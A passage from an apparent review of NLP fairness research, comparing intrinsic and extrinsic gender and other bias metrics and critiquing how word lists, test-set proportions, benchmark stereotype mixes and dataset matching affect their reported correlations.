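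The choice of occupations mattered too. Selvam and colleagues rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. The scores of three of the five systems overlapped considerably, so their order depended on the sample. The scores varied less with a quarter or half of the occupations. A benchmark with more varied examples should therefore give steadier rankings, and reporting the spread across samples would show which differences between models are too small to trust.

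### Word lists

Metrics such as WEAT use lists of words to represent a concept, and the choice of list can also affect the score. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 papers and tested how much this choice affects intrinsic measurements on single word vectors.

One study trained vectors on book reviews and measured how close words for women were to unpleasant words, using six published lists of words for women. One list began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "lady", "nun" and "heroine". The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but widely varying results for history and biography. Depending on the list, a researcher could conclude that the latter two genres were equally negative about women or that they differed greatly. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated the study and reproduced most of its results.

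Some lists also contain the association they are supposed to detect. One list for domestic work includes "mom", so it is bound to show some connection between domestic work and words for women. A list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may appear more often in texts about some groups for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Antoniak and Mimno recommend checking any result against alternative lists. Orgad and colleagues did some of this when they chose CEAT's lists for RoBERTa, but they selected the only ones that had detected bias, which does not show that several lists agree.

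### The share of women and men in the test set

A bias score can change with the proportions of examples, even if every sentence stays the same. Orgad and Belinkov demonstrated this with extrinsic metrics on Bias in Bios. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on the original biographies and evaluated it on three test sets. One kept the original proportions of women and men. For the other two, they equalised the numbers of women and men in every occupation by subsampling or oversampling, as Orgad and colleagues had done with training data.

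| Extrinsic metric | Original test set | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gaps, correlation with % women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate gaps, correlation with % women | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision gaps, correlation with % women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision gaps, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Independence gap | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation gap | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
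| Sufficiency gap | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The correlation for precision gaps went from strongly positive to strongly negative. On the original test set, the labels for "nurse" and other occupations with many women were more reliable for women than for men, but on the balanced sets the label "nurse" was less reliable for women.

This can happen without any change in the classifier. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of women nurses and 80% of men nurses. It also wrongly labels 80 of 4,000 women in other occupations as nurses, compared with 20 of 4,000 men, because most nurses in its training data were women.

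| Test set | Women nurses | Men nurses | Precision for women | Precision for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 810/890 = 0.91 | 80/100 = 0.80 | +0.11 |
| Oversampled | 900 | 900 | 810/890 = 0.91 | 720/740 = 0.97 | −0.06 |
| Subsampled | 100 | 100 | 90/170 = 0.53 | 80/100 = 0.80 | −0.27 |

In the original set, the 80 women wrongly labelled as nurses are few compared with the 810 real nurses. In the subsampled set, only 90 women are correctly labelled as nurses, so the same 80 mistakes make up almost half of the women with that label. The effect is the opposite for occupations with mostly men, and together these shifts reverse the correlation. The gap in true positive rates is 0.10 in all three sets because it is calculated only from people who really are nurses. This is also why the actual correlations for true positive rates barely changed.

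The sufficiency gap depends on the proportions for a similar reason, since it compares the true occupations of people who receive the same predicted label. Oversampling cut the gap by more than half, and subsampling made it nearly five times as large. Of the metrics in the dataset swap, compression on biographies tracked this one most closely. But Orgad and colleagues used balanced test data, so that relationship may not hold for the original proportions.

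Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets because the data used to measure a model's bias should be as unbiased as possible. That makes sense for studying how the classifier uses gender. But a recruiter may want to know how far to trust the label "nurse" for women and for men among real applicants. That requires measuring precision on a realistic mix of examples, which may give the opposite answer. For precision-based metrics, a study should report the mix along with the score.

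### Two benchmarks with different stereotypes

The mix of examples can also differ in subject matter. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are popular benchmarks made up of sentence pairs written by crowd workers. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. In one CrowS-Pairs example, washing the dishes was the wife's duty in one sentence and the husband's in the other. Since the benchmarks are similar in purpose and design, one would expect them to rank models similarly.

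Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found only a weak relationship. They scored 19 models, made up of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models and debiased versions of them. To score a sentence, they hide each word in turn and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | the other words in s)

A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence has the higher total, so a score of 50 means no overall preference. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call this metric intrinsic, but it is extrinsic by Orgad and Belinkov's definition.

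They compared the benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.325 for the original sentences. They then removed or rewrote problematic pairs so that only the gender differed in each pair. For example, "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" became one pair about a nurturing mother or father and another about a masculine father or mother. This left 410 pairs and raised the correlation to 0.447.

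The edited benchmarks still covered different stereotypes. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar sorted the pairs into four categories: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0% of StereoSet. When they weighted the categories equally, the correlation rose to 0.667. With a slightly different way of scoring words, the correlation rose from 0.289 to 0.346 after editing and to 0.571 after weighting.

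The pattern supports the idea that the mix of stereotypes explains part of the disagreement, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. With 19 models, the rough 95% intervals are 0 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.447 and 0.3 to 0.86 for one of 0.667. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are versions of each other. Balancing also puts a lot of weight on a few examples. Personality traits and physical characteristics together account for only about 22 of the 187 pairs in the edited CrowS-Pairs, but for half of its balanced score.

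Some disagreement remained within the categories. The two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.787 for personality traits but only 0.303 for roles and behaviours, so balancing the categories isn't enough to make the benchmarks interchangeable. ALBERT-large scored an almost neutral 50.3 on the edited CrowS-Pairs but 62.2 on StereoSet, and balancing narrowed the gap only slightly, to 51.7 and 61.0. A researcher who used only CrowS-Pairs could have concluded that the model had no gender bias.

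### A rewording check on current models

Most of these studies used models from 2022 or earlier, which are small by current standards. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) ran a rewording check on two recent commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14, in November 2026. Their study measures geographic bias rather than gender bias, and its metric is extrinsic, based on the ratings the models give to places.

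Wongso and colleagues asked the models to rate 500 locations on questions such as the average intelligence of the residents, giving either coordinates or a place name. They then correlated the ratings with infant mortality, their proxy for poor living conditions. A negative correlation means that the models tended to rate people in poorer places lower. The researchers repeated the test with a reworded introduction, a paraphrased question, a scale from 1 to 5 instead of 0.0 to 9.9, and a reversed scale on which 0.0 was the highest rating.

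| Wording | GPT-6 Luna, coordinates | GPT-6 Luna, place names | Jev-1.14, coordinates | Jev-1.14, place names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.75 | −0.89 |
| Paraphrased question | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.73 | −0.83 |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.76 | −0.87 |

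For Jev-1.14, the correlation hardly changed with the wording. GPT-6 Luna's varied much more, though it stayed negative and was near zero only once. Both were more stable than RoBERTa's result on the masked-word test, where changing one verb turned a preference for female words into one for male words. But the tests differ too much for this comparison to show whether newer models are generally less sensitive to wording.

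GPT-6 Luna's refusal rate varied much more. With coordinates, it declined 10% of the intelligence questions in the original wording, none when they were paraphrased, and 61% on the reversed scale. The study's overall bias score multiplies the correlation by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. The score is −0.48 × 0.10 × 0.90² = −0.039 for the original wording and −0.49 × 0.14 × 0.39² = −0.010 for the reversed scale. The measured bias fell by about three quarters because the model answered fewer questions, even though the correlation was almost the same and the ratings were more spread out.

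## Do other studies find that matching the data links intrinsic and extrinsic bias?

Other researchers have compared intrinsic and extrinsic metrics on more models than Orgad and Belinkov did in their dataset swap, but they don't all match the same thing. Some match the text, while others match the word lists, the social groups or the kind of bias, such as toxicity.

### Word vectors with more and less bias

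In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores correlate with biased behaviour. They used word2vec and fastText, which, like GloVe, store one vector per word. fastText builds its vectors partly from word fragments, so "childish" shares components with "child".

To calculate a correlation, they needed vectors with different amounts of bias. Sometimes they removed up to 5% of the text before training. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, and deleting ones like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. Other times they adjusted the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and closer to "analyst", or the reverse. For each set of vectors they calculated WEAT, trained a system for a task with the vectors frozen, and measured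 its gaps in precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate).

The tasks were English coreference, tested on WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. Combining two kinds of vector, two gaps and eight pairings of a task with a WEAT test gave 32 correlations from hundreds of trained models.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent pattern. In coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec but no significant one for fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive when they adjusted finished vectors and moderately negative when they removed training sentences, so the two cancelled out. There was no positive correlation for gender bias in Spanish. They advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself. *Status Association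 Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise warns that an intrinsic score can change while behaviour stays the same.

Measuring bias in these vectors requires no sentences, so the only text to match was their training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues matched it by training on Wikipedia for coreference and on tweets for hate speech. The link was still weaker for hate speech, even though the vectors and the task both used tweets. They attribute the clearer result for coreference to WinoBias and WEAT both dealing with careers. By contrast, a WEAT test on science and art has little to do with whether a system overlooks abuse aimed at women.

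WEAT also had no consistent relationship with the system's behaviour in their test for bias against migrants. The test compares names common among migrants and non-migrants with pleasant and unpleasant words, which fits hate speech fairly well. But people on Twitter usually refer to each other by @mentions, so the names rarely appear in the tweets. Even a suitable concept may not be enough if the words used to test it are rare in the data.

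### Word lists from the task's own data

Katô and Miyao (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, 2024) suspected that the unsuitable word lists had hidden a real relationship. They repeated the English experiments with lists taken from the datasets that the extrinsic metrics use. For WinoBias, they compared that dataset's stereotypically male and female professions with "he", "him", "she" and "her".

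Hate speech data has no ready-made lists, so they looked for words that are unusually common in tweets with a particular label, such as hateful tweets or tweets about women. The score for a word w and a label l is

PMI(l, w) = log₂ [P(w | l) ÷ P(w)],

where P(w | l) is the word's share of all words in tweets with that label, and P(w) is its expected share across all the labels, weighted by how common each label is. Suppose 20% of tweets are hateful, and a word makes up 0.04% of the words in those tweets and 0.01% in the rest. Its overall share is 0.016%, so its score is log₂ 2.5 = 1.3. A word equally common in both would score 0. They took the 40 highest-scoring words that appeared in at least ten tweets and chose the final list by hand.

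Besides WEAT, they used a metric that relies on a small classifier, as compression does. For WinoBias, the classifier learns to tell male words from female words and then rates the professions. If it gives stereotypically female jobs an average "female" probability of 0.7 and stereotypically male jobs 0.3, the score is (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Katô and Miyao found that intrinsic bias had moderate to high correlations with some extrinsic metrics and little or none with others. So the mismatch in the earlier study was a reasonable concern, but it can't explain every missing correlation. Even when both metrics cover the same professions, a system may learn its bias from its task data instead of the word vectors.

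### Nineteen language models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied gender, racial and religious bias in 19 pre-trained language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, rather than in word vectors. They tried matching the kind of bias, the social groups and the text separately.

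Only one of Cao and colleagues' three intrinsic metrics, CEAT, uses representations. The other two, including StereoSet, use the probabilities a model gives to words, which makes them extrinsic by Orgad and Belinkov's definition. For two of the metrics they call extrinsic, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments or hate speech and measured false positive rates on texts that mention each group. For the others, the models continued prompts from BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings from Wikipedia, and classifiers rated the generated text for toxicity, sentiment or stereotypes.

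They summarised each metric by its variance across groups. If generated text about men has an average toxicity of 0.10 and text about women 0.14, each is 0.02 from the mean, and the variance is 0.0004. Swapping the two numbers gives the same variance. A high correlation between two metrics therefore shows that the differences between groups are large in the same models, but not that the same group fares worse on both metrics.

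#### Matching the kind of bias

CEAT originally compared groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, which relate more to sentiment than to toxicity. Cao and colleagues replaced them with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "pathetic", and 20 words typical of non-toxic comments, such as "thank" and "respect". They chose both lists from the toxic comment dataset. The table gives CEAT's correlation with each extrinsic metric before and after the change.

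| Extrinsic metric | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False positives, hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity metrics rose and one stayed the same, raising the average from 0.11 to 0.39. The correlation with sentiment fell for gender and race but not for religion. One would expect it to fall if the new words had made CEAT more specific to toxicity.

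CEAT took its vectors from Reddit comments throughout, although the words came from the toxic comment dataset. If sharing a source with the task data explained the stronger correlations, those with false positives on toxic comments should have risen most. They rose least, by an average of 0.15, compared with 0.34 for hate speech and 0.36 for the toxicity of generated text, whose prompts came from Wikipedia.

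Fine-tuning may also explain this order. The models generated text without any fine-tuning, so CEAT and BOLD measured the same models. The toxic comment classifiers, however, were fine-tuned after the CEAT measurement, and Steed and colleagues found for occupations that fine-tuning data can matter much more than the pre-trained model.

The correlation of 0.91 is the highest of twelve correlations and is based on only 12 models. Cao and colleagues left ALBERT, DistilRoBERTa and XLNet out of the BOLD tests because they are poorly suited to generating text. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97, and even 0.70 would be a strong correlation. However, that calculation treats the models as independent, and several are different sizes of the same model. One or two models with an unusually large variance could also produce much of the correlation.

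#### Matching the groups and the text

For race, StereoSet covers more than thirty nationalities and ethnic groups, while BOLD covers four broad groups. Cao and colleagues recalculated the scores using only Black, Hispanic, Asian and White people, using StereoSet's sentences about Japanese people for the Asian group and British people for the White group. The correlation between StereoSet and BOLD's regard metric, which rates how favourably a text portrays a group, rose from −0.08 to 0.19 (p = 0.56). The correlation with BOLD's stereotype metric rose from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80).

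They then matched the text by having the models continue StereoSet contexts instead of BOLD prompts. StereoSet's sentences come from crowd workers asked to write about stereotypes, whereas BOLD's come from an encyclopedia. A typical BOLD prompt begins "A musician is a person who", while a StereoSet context might be "Yemen is far away." With the text matched, the correlation between the two stereotype metrics for race went from −0.18 to 0.02 (p = 0.98).

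Cao and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement, but 12 models are too few to show that there was one. With that many models, a measured correlation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.59. The changes from matching the groups are just as uncertain.

Cao and colleagues also matched the data in the opposite direction from the one Orgad and Belinkov recommend. They computed the extrinsic metric on the intrinsic metric's text, rather than the intrinsic metric on task data. Neither metric used representations, and no model had learned a task from StereoSet. The small change from −0.18 to 0.02 is therefore weak evidence against matching representations to a trained task.

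Removing unsuitable text had a larger effect than changing its source. Some of BOLD's prompts about religion contained toxic or stereotyped statements, which could lead any model to write something negative. After Cao and colleagues filtered out the most extreme prompts, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment rose from −0.42 to 0.11. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. For five prompts about Islam, raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of GPT-2's texts that were negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. So a poor correlation can come from noise in the extrinsic metric even if the intrinsic one works well.

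Katô and Miyao also object that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so their levels of bias may have been too similar for a correlation to show. Sivakumar and colleagues, who studied prompted models, instead blame comparisons between different kinds of score, such as sentence probabilities and a classifier's ratings.

### A possible link without matched text

Delobelle and colleagues found that templates might predict bias in an occupation classifier, which would mean that intrinsic metrics can work without task data. Besides comparing templates with each other, they measured five pre-trained models with several intrinsic metrics and fine-tuned the models on three extrinsic tests, including Bias in Bios.

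One intrinsic metric inserts words into SEAT's templates but uses the inserted word's own vector instead of the start marker's. It correlated strongly, at about −0.8, with the gaps in true positive rates on biographies. Both measurements concern gender, but the templates contain nothing like a biography.

With only five models, two unrelated metrics would reach a correlation of that size about one time in ten, and Delobelle and colleagues tested many pairs. The negative sign is also hard to interpret. They expected a negative correlation because the Bias in Bios score rises with bias, but the template score normally rises with bias too. Unless the template score was reversed here, the result means that models with stronger stereotypes treated women and men more equally. Delobelle and colleagues see no convincing evidence of a general link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, though they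 still suggest using this template metric to supplement tests on actual tasks.

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) gives another example for newer models, using a bias score computed from representations without a hand-made test set. On two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, this score correlated positively with every behavioural metric in the study, with a correlation close to 1 for the absolute difference in F1. Among occupations on which SEAT had found significant bias, the score also correlated with SEAT, at 0.79 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger one. However, these SEAT correlations compare occupations within one model, and a metric that works for finding a model's most stereotyped occupations may not work for comparing the bias of two models.

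### Bias about a group and fairness to its members

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that there may be no link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. They use "association bias" for differences in how a model represents words about social groups, which is what WEAT measures. They use "empirical fairness" to mean that a system works equally well for users from every group.

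Their thought experiment has four groups of people, who live in the north, east, west and south of a country. They all express feelings with the same seven words. Three are ordinary words for negative, positive and neutral feelings. The other four are "northern", "eastern", "western" and "southern", which people use only to complain. Nobody complains about their own region. Northerners complain about the east, easterners about the west, westerners about the south and southerners about the north.

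If southerners use "northern" when they complain, a classifier trained on their texts will associate the word with negative sentiment. That looks like a bias against northerners, so a researcher removes the association. This doesn't help northerners, who never use the word, but it harms southerners, because the classifier loses a clue it needs to recognise their complaints.

Debiasing words about a group would help that group's members only if they used those words more often than other people, or in different ways. Cabello and colleagues call this premise the In-Group Affinity Assumption and cite several studies that contradict it. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. On Twitter, Democrats mention Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans do. The main exception is slurs that the targeted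 group has reclaimed.

The argument shows that independence is possible, but not that it is common. It also applies less directly to Bias in Bios, where many people wrote their own biographies, so the person described is often the person the classifier serves. Cabello and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of fairness differs from most extrinsic metrics. For coreference, they would compare sentences written by women and men, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared sentences about women and men.

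### Thirteen models and people's word choices

Cabello and colleagues also tested 13 pre-trained models. They measured association bias using "he", "she" and 60 professions, either in templates or without a sentence around them. They measured fairness using sentences in which women and men had filled in a missing word, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", and compared how well each model's guesses matched each gender's answers.

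So they matched neither the text nor the kind of bias. A strong association between "nurse" and "she" is little reason to expect worse guesses about what women think Cal did next. The lack of correlation here is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with matched data.

They report only the direction of each correlation, but its size can be calculated from the scores they publish for every model. The table gives the sizes for the two metrics that use representations. One fairness metric is the gender gap in how often the model's first guess is correct. The other gives partial credit for lower guesses, such as half a point if the right word comes second.

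| Intrinsic metric | Gap in correct first guesses | Gap with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the word alone | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Vector of the word in a template | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Positive values mean that models with more association bias also had larger gaps. With 13 independent models, a correlation of about 0.55 or more would be unlikely to arise by chance, so 0.61 would be significant on its own. But it is one of four correlations, and several of the models are closely related, so it is only weak evidence of a link. Even so, it counts against the conclusion that the two are uncorrelated. Delobelle and colleagues found that the template metric in the bottom row correlated strongly with gaps in occupation prediction. With more models and a different extrinsic metric, that correlation almost disappeared.

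### Matched text with no clear link

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) challenges matched measurement more directly. Shen, Han and colleagues computed the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics on task data and for the same groups. Their intrinsic metric is leakage, which measures how accurately a small neural network can recover a person's group from a classifier's final representations.

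For the extrinsic metric, they took the gaps in true positive rates and calculated the root mean square,

GAP = √(average of the squared gaps),

so that gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 in two occupations give √0.05 = 0.22. Their fairness score is 1 minus this number.

They trained classifiers without debiasing and with seven debiasing methods, five times each, on two tasks, one of which was occupation prediction on Bias in Bios. The table shows average results for some of the methods, as percentages.

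| Method | Fairness | Gender leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Training against a network that tries to detect gender | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Mixing the representations of women and men | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Adjusting how often each group appears in training | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Giving the classifier the person's gender | 90.4 | 100.0 |

The method with the least leakage was slightly less fair than no debiasing. Giving the classifier each person's gender made leakage complete, yet fairness rose by about 5 points. Across all the methods, the correlation between low leakage and high fairness was −0.222. It was 0.072 for the other task, predicting the sentiment of tweets in African American English or Standard American English.

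The two opposite approaches both improved fairness there. Mixing the representations raised fairness from 61.2 to 88.1 and reduced leakage of the dialect from 87.9% to 54.2%, which is close to guessing. Supplying the dialect raised fairness to 90.1.

Some features of the study could have hidden a link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. On biographies, five of the eight kinds of classifier had leakage between 97% and 100%, which leaves little room to distinguish them. Compression might have separated them better. Shen and colleagues also deliberately included a method that uses gender to make predictions fairer, which breaks the usual connection between the two kinds of bias. To calculate the correlations, they drew 20,000 simulated points for each of five families of methods, but these points add no information beyond the original training runs.

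Still, the result agrees with part of what Orgad and colleagues found. A correlation of −0.222 corresponds to an R² of about 0.05, roughly what they found between compression and the true positive rate gaps before retraining the classification layer. Shen and colleagues did not try retraining, which had strengthened the link in Orgad and colleagues' study.

### Text or concepts?

The table compares what each study matched. "Kind of bias" means that both metrics concern a similar association or harm.

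| Study | Matched | Not matched | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, coreference | broad theme of careers | exact word lists | moderate for word2vec, none for fastText |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, hate speech | source of training text | kind of bias, in most tests | no consistent link |
| Katô and Miyao | word lists and kind of bias | varies by task | moderate to high for some metrics, little or none for others |
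| Cao and colleagues, toxicity words | kind of bias | measuring text | average rose from 0.11 to 0.39 |
| Cao and colleagues, StereoSet prompts | text and broad kind of bias | way of scoring | −0.18 → 0.02 |
| Delobelle and colleagues, templates | gender | text | about −0.8, with five models |
| Cabello and colleagues | gender | text and kind of bias | −0.15 to 0.61 |
| Shen and colleagues | text and groups | information in the representations and errors in predictions | −0.222 and 0.072 |

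Matching the kind of bias has somewhat better support than matching the text alone. It raised most of the toxicity correlations even though the measuring text stayed the same, and the benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also agreed better once they covered a similar mix of stereotypes. The evidence for matching the text comes mainly from Orgad and Belinkov's swap, which may also have changed the concept being measured, from the gender of real people to the stereotypical gender of professions. That change could explain part of the fall in R².

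None of these studies varied the text and the concept independently for the same fine-tuned models. The two are hard to separate because a dataset's text limits which biases researchers can measure with it. Task data has the advantage of containing the situations in which the classifier makes decisions. But the results on biographies and tweets show that a probe can use the same text and predict the relevant groups without indicating how fairly the classifier treats them.

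## Is the argument for matching the dataset to the trained task sound?

Spelled out as premises and a conclusion, the case that Orgad and Belinkov make for matching runs as follows:

1. Researchers want an intrinsic score as a sign of the bias that a model acquired for its task.
2. That bias shows in the model's representations of task text.
3. Other text may not reveal it.
4. Therefore, researchers should compute the intrinsic metric on task data.

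The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the gender information a metric finds in task text is a sign of bias, rather than something there is good reason for the model to represent.

### What the score is for

The first premise reflects one purpose for measuring bias, and researchers can have others. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons to look inside a model: to find the cause of a harmful output, such as a translation system giving professions stereotypical genders, and to anticipate how the model will behave in an untested setting. Text from the trained task is an obvious place to look for a cause, but there is no particular reason to prefer it for predicting behaviour elsewhere. The argument therefore applies best to a developer who wants to know how a classifier does the one job it is used for.

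### Bias outside the representations

The second premise is only partly true, because some of a classifier's bias can be in the classification layer. Orgad and colleagues trained only that layer and showed that two classifiers can share the same representations but differ greatly in biased behaviour. An intrinsic metric has the form I(g(X), Z), which leaves out the classification layer f, so it gives both classifiers the same score on any given dataset.

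A successful probe also does not show that the classifier uses gender. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's synthetic task did not require it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests for use by removing the property from the model's vectors and checking whether the predictions change. A change could also come from general damage to the vectors, so the method includes a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, as described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). If the random removal changes the predictions just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the model relied on the property.

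The retriever experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that a model can also use gender without this causing the gap between women and men, since removing gender information worsened the answers but left the gap unchanged. So task text can show what gender information is available to the classifier, but finding out how the classifier uses it requires an intervention.

### Bias that task text hides

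The claim that other text *may* not reveal the bias is modest, and the result for RoBERTa on WinoBias is enough to support it. It justifies using task data by default, but doesn't rule out other approaches. For instance, the representation-based score in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* tracked behavioural metrics on two Gemma models without a hand-made test set.

A bigger difficulty is that text from the task may not reveal the bias either. The coreference systems were trained on OntoNotes, which mentions each profession so rarely that Orgad and colleagues considered its gender statistics for professions unreliable. OntoNotes would therefore provide few useful examples for a probe of job stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues had already found that swapping genders in ordinary documents barely affected a coreference system that did much worse on anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences. Researchers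 write such test sentences because everyday text contains few cases in which a stereotype could decide the answer.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* draws on a distinction between contexts with too little information, where a stereotype may fill the gap, and contexts with enough evidence to settle the answer. A biography that describes ten years of performing heart operations leaves little room for a stereotype, while one that mentions only a hospital and a university leaves more. An average over all biographies could hide a strong bias in the vague ones, so measuring on task data would work better if researchers also reported results for vague cases separately.

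### Three kinds of match

"Closely related to the task" could mean three different things:

- **The same source as the training data.** For an occupation classifier trained on Bias in Bios, this would be other biographies from that dataset.
- **The test set of the extrinsic metric.** The probe and the extrinsic metric use the same examples, whatever the model was trained on.
- **Another dataset for the same task.** For the occupation classifier, this might be biographies from a different collection.

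The table shows which of these each measurement of compression in the two 2022 papers satisfied.

| Models and measuring dataset | Training source | Extrinsic test set | Another dataset for the task | Link with biased behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation classifiers, biographies | yes | yes | no | weak before retraining, moderate for some metrics after |
| Coreference systems, WinoBias | no | yes | yes | strong for most metrics, mainly between two clusters |
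| Occupation classifiers, WinoBias | no | no | no | none |

The held-out biographies matched both the training source and the extrinsic test set, so the occupation result can't show which match mattered. If the coreference result is reliable despite the two clusters, the intrinsic dataset doesn't need to share a source with the training data.

The only kind of match common to both positive results is that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics used the same test set. Orgad and Belinkov describe a correlation that disappeared when the two metrics were "not measured on the same dataset". Their recommendation is broader, since text can be closely related to a task without being the extrinsic test set. Neither paper tested a probe on one set of biographies against an extrinsic metric on another, which is the case that would matter most in practice. Cao and colleagues tried a similar idea by running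 the extrinsic metric on the intrinsic metric's text. This had no clear effect, but their models had not been trained on a task from that text.

### Two metrics on the same examples

If the two metrics agree because they share a test set, peculiarities in the examples might explain part of the agreement. This would be a method effect, a term from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies measurement. Van der Wal and colleagues define it as a correlation between scores that comes from similar methods rather than from a relationship between the things being measured.

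Chance differences between test sets could have produced such an effect in the occupation experiment. The random seed determined how the biographies were split, so classifiers with different seeds had different test sets. If one set contained more biographies with strongly gendered wording, the probe would detect gender more easily, and the classifier might also treat women and men more differently. Compression and the extrinsic score would then both rise without any difference between the models.

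Chance differences between the test sets are unlikely to explain much of the result. Before balancing, each test set contained a quarter of the nearly 400,000 biographies. Rare occupations are more affected by chance (a typical test set had only about 34 women rappers), but a few unusual rapper biographies would hardly affect compression, which the probe computes over tens of thousands of people. The experiments also used the same ten seeds for all four kinds of training data, so differences between their average scores can't come from differences between the test sets.

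Peculiarities of the whole dataset are harder to rule out. For example, a debiasing method could change how a model handles pronouns, and this would affect both metrics on Bias in Bios. The correlation would be real, but it might not hold for first-person CVs, which don't refer to the applicant as "he" or "she". Computing the two metrics on different halves of Bias in Bios would rule out chance peculiarities, but not those shared by the whole dataset.

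van der Wal and colleagues recommend comparing a measure with several others, some that share its method and some that share its subject. Here, that could mean training probes for a property unrelated to gender, such as whether a biography mentions a university. If compression of that property tracked the gender gaps equally well, compression would probably be measuring how much detail a vector preserves. Orgad and colleagues probed only for gender. Since a probe can extract gender from biographies even with a random network, this check would be especially useful.

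### Why not measure the predictions?

Fine-tuning requires texts with correct answers, and a gender probe requires texts with gender labels. Anyone who can probe a classifier on held-out task data therefore usually has what they need to measure bias in its predictions directly, so on this view matched measurement is unnecessary in most cases where it is possible.

The best reply is that predictions can't reveal superficial debiasing, whereas compression showed signs of it in the subsampled classifiers. But retraining the classification layer tests for the same problem more directly, and it takes little compute because only a single linear layer is trained. Its main disadvantage is that it needs correct answers as well as gender labels, while compression needs only gender labels. For example, a company might have thousands of CVs labelled with gender but not suitability. It could compare how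 often the classifier selects women and men, but it couldn't retrain the layer on those CVs. It could also measure compression to learn more about how the model still represents gender.

Orgad and colleagues suggest using compression when there is "little or no testing data", but this advice is hard to follow if the dataset must match the trained task. A developer with few test examples also has few examples for a probe, and compression depends on the size of the dataset. The paper's results for biographies come from a very large dataset.

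### Models reused for another task

Superficial debiasing matters most when someone reuses a model, but reuse also makes it unclear which task the dataset should match. Suppose a developer debiases an occupation classifier, and another company builds a filter for abusive comments on top of the classifier's language model. The model was trained on biographies, but its mistakes will now affect people who write comments or are mentioned in them. Matching the dataset to the original task would mean measuring bias on biographies, which are less relevant here than comments.

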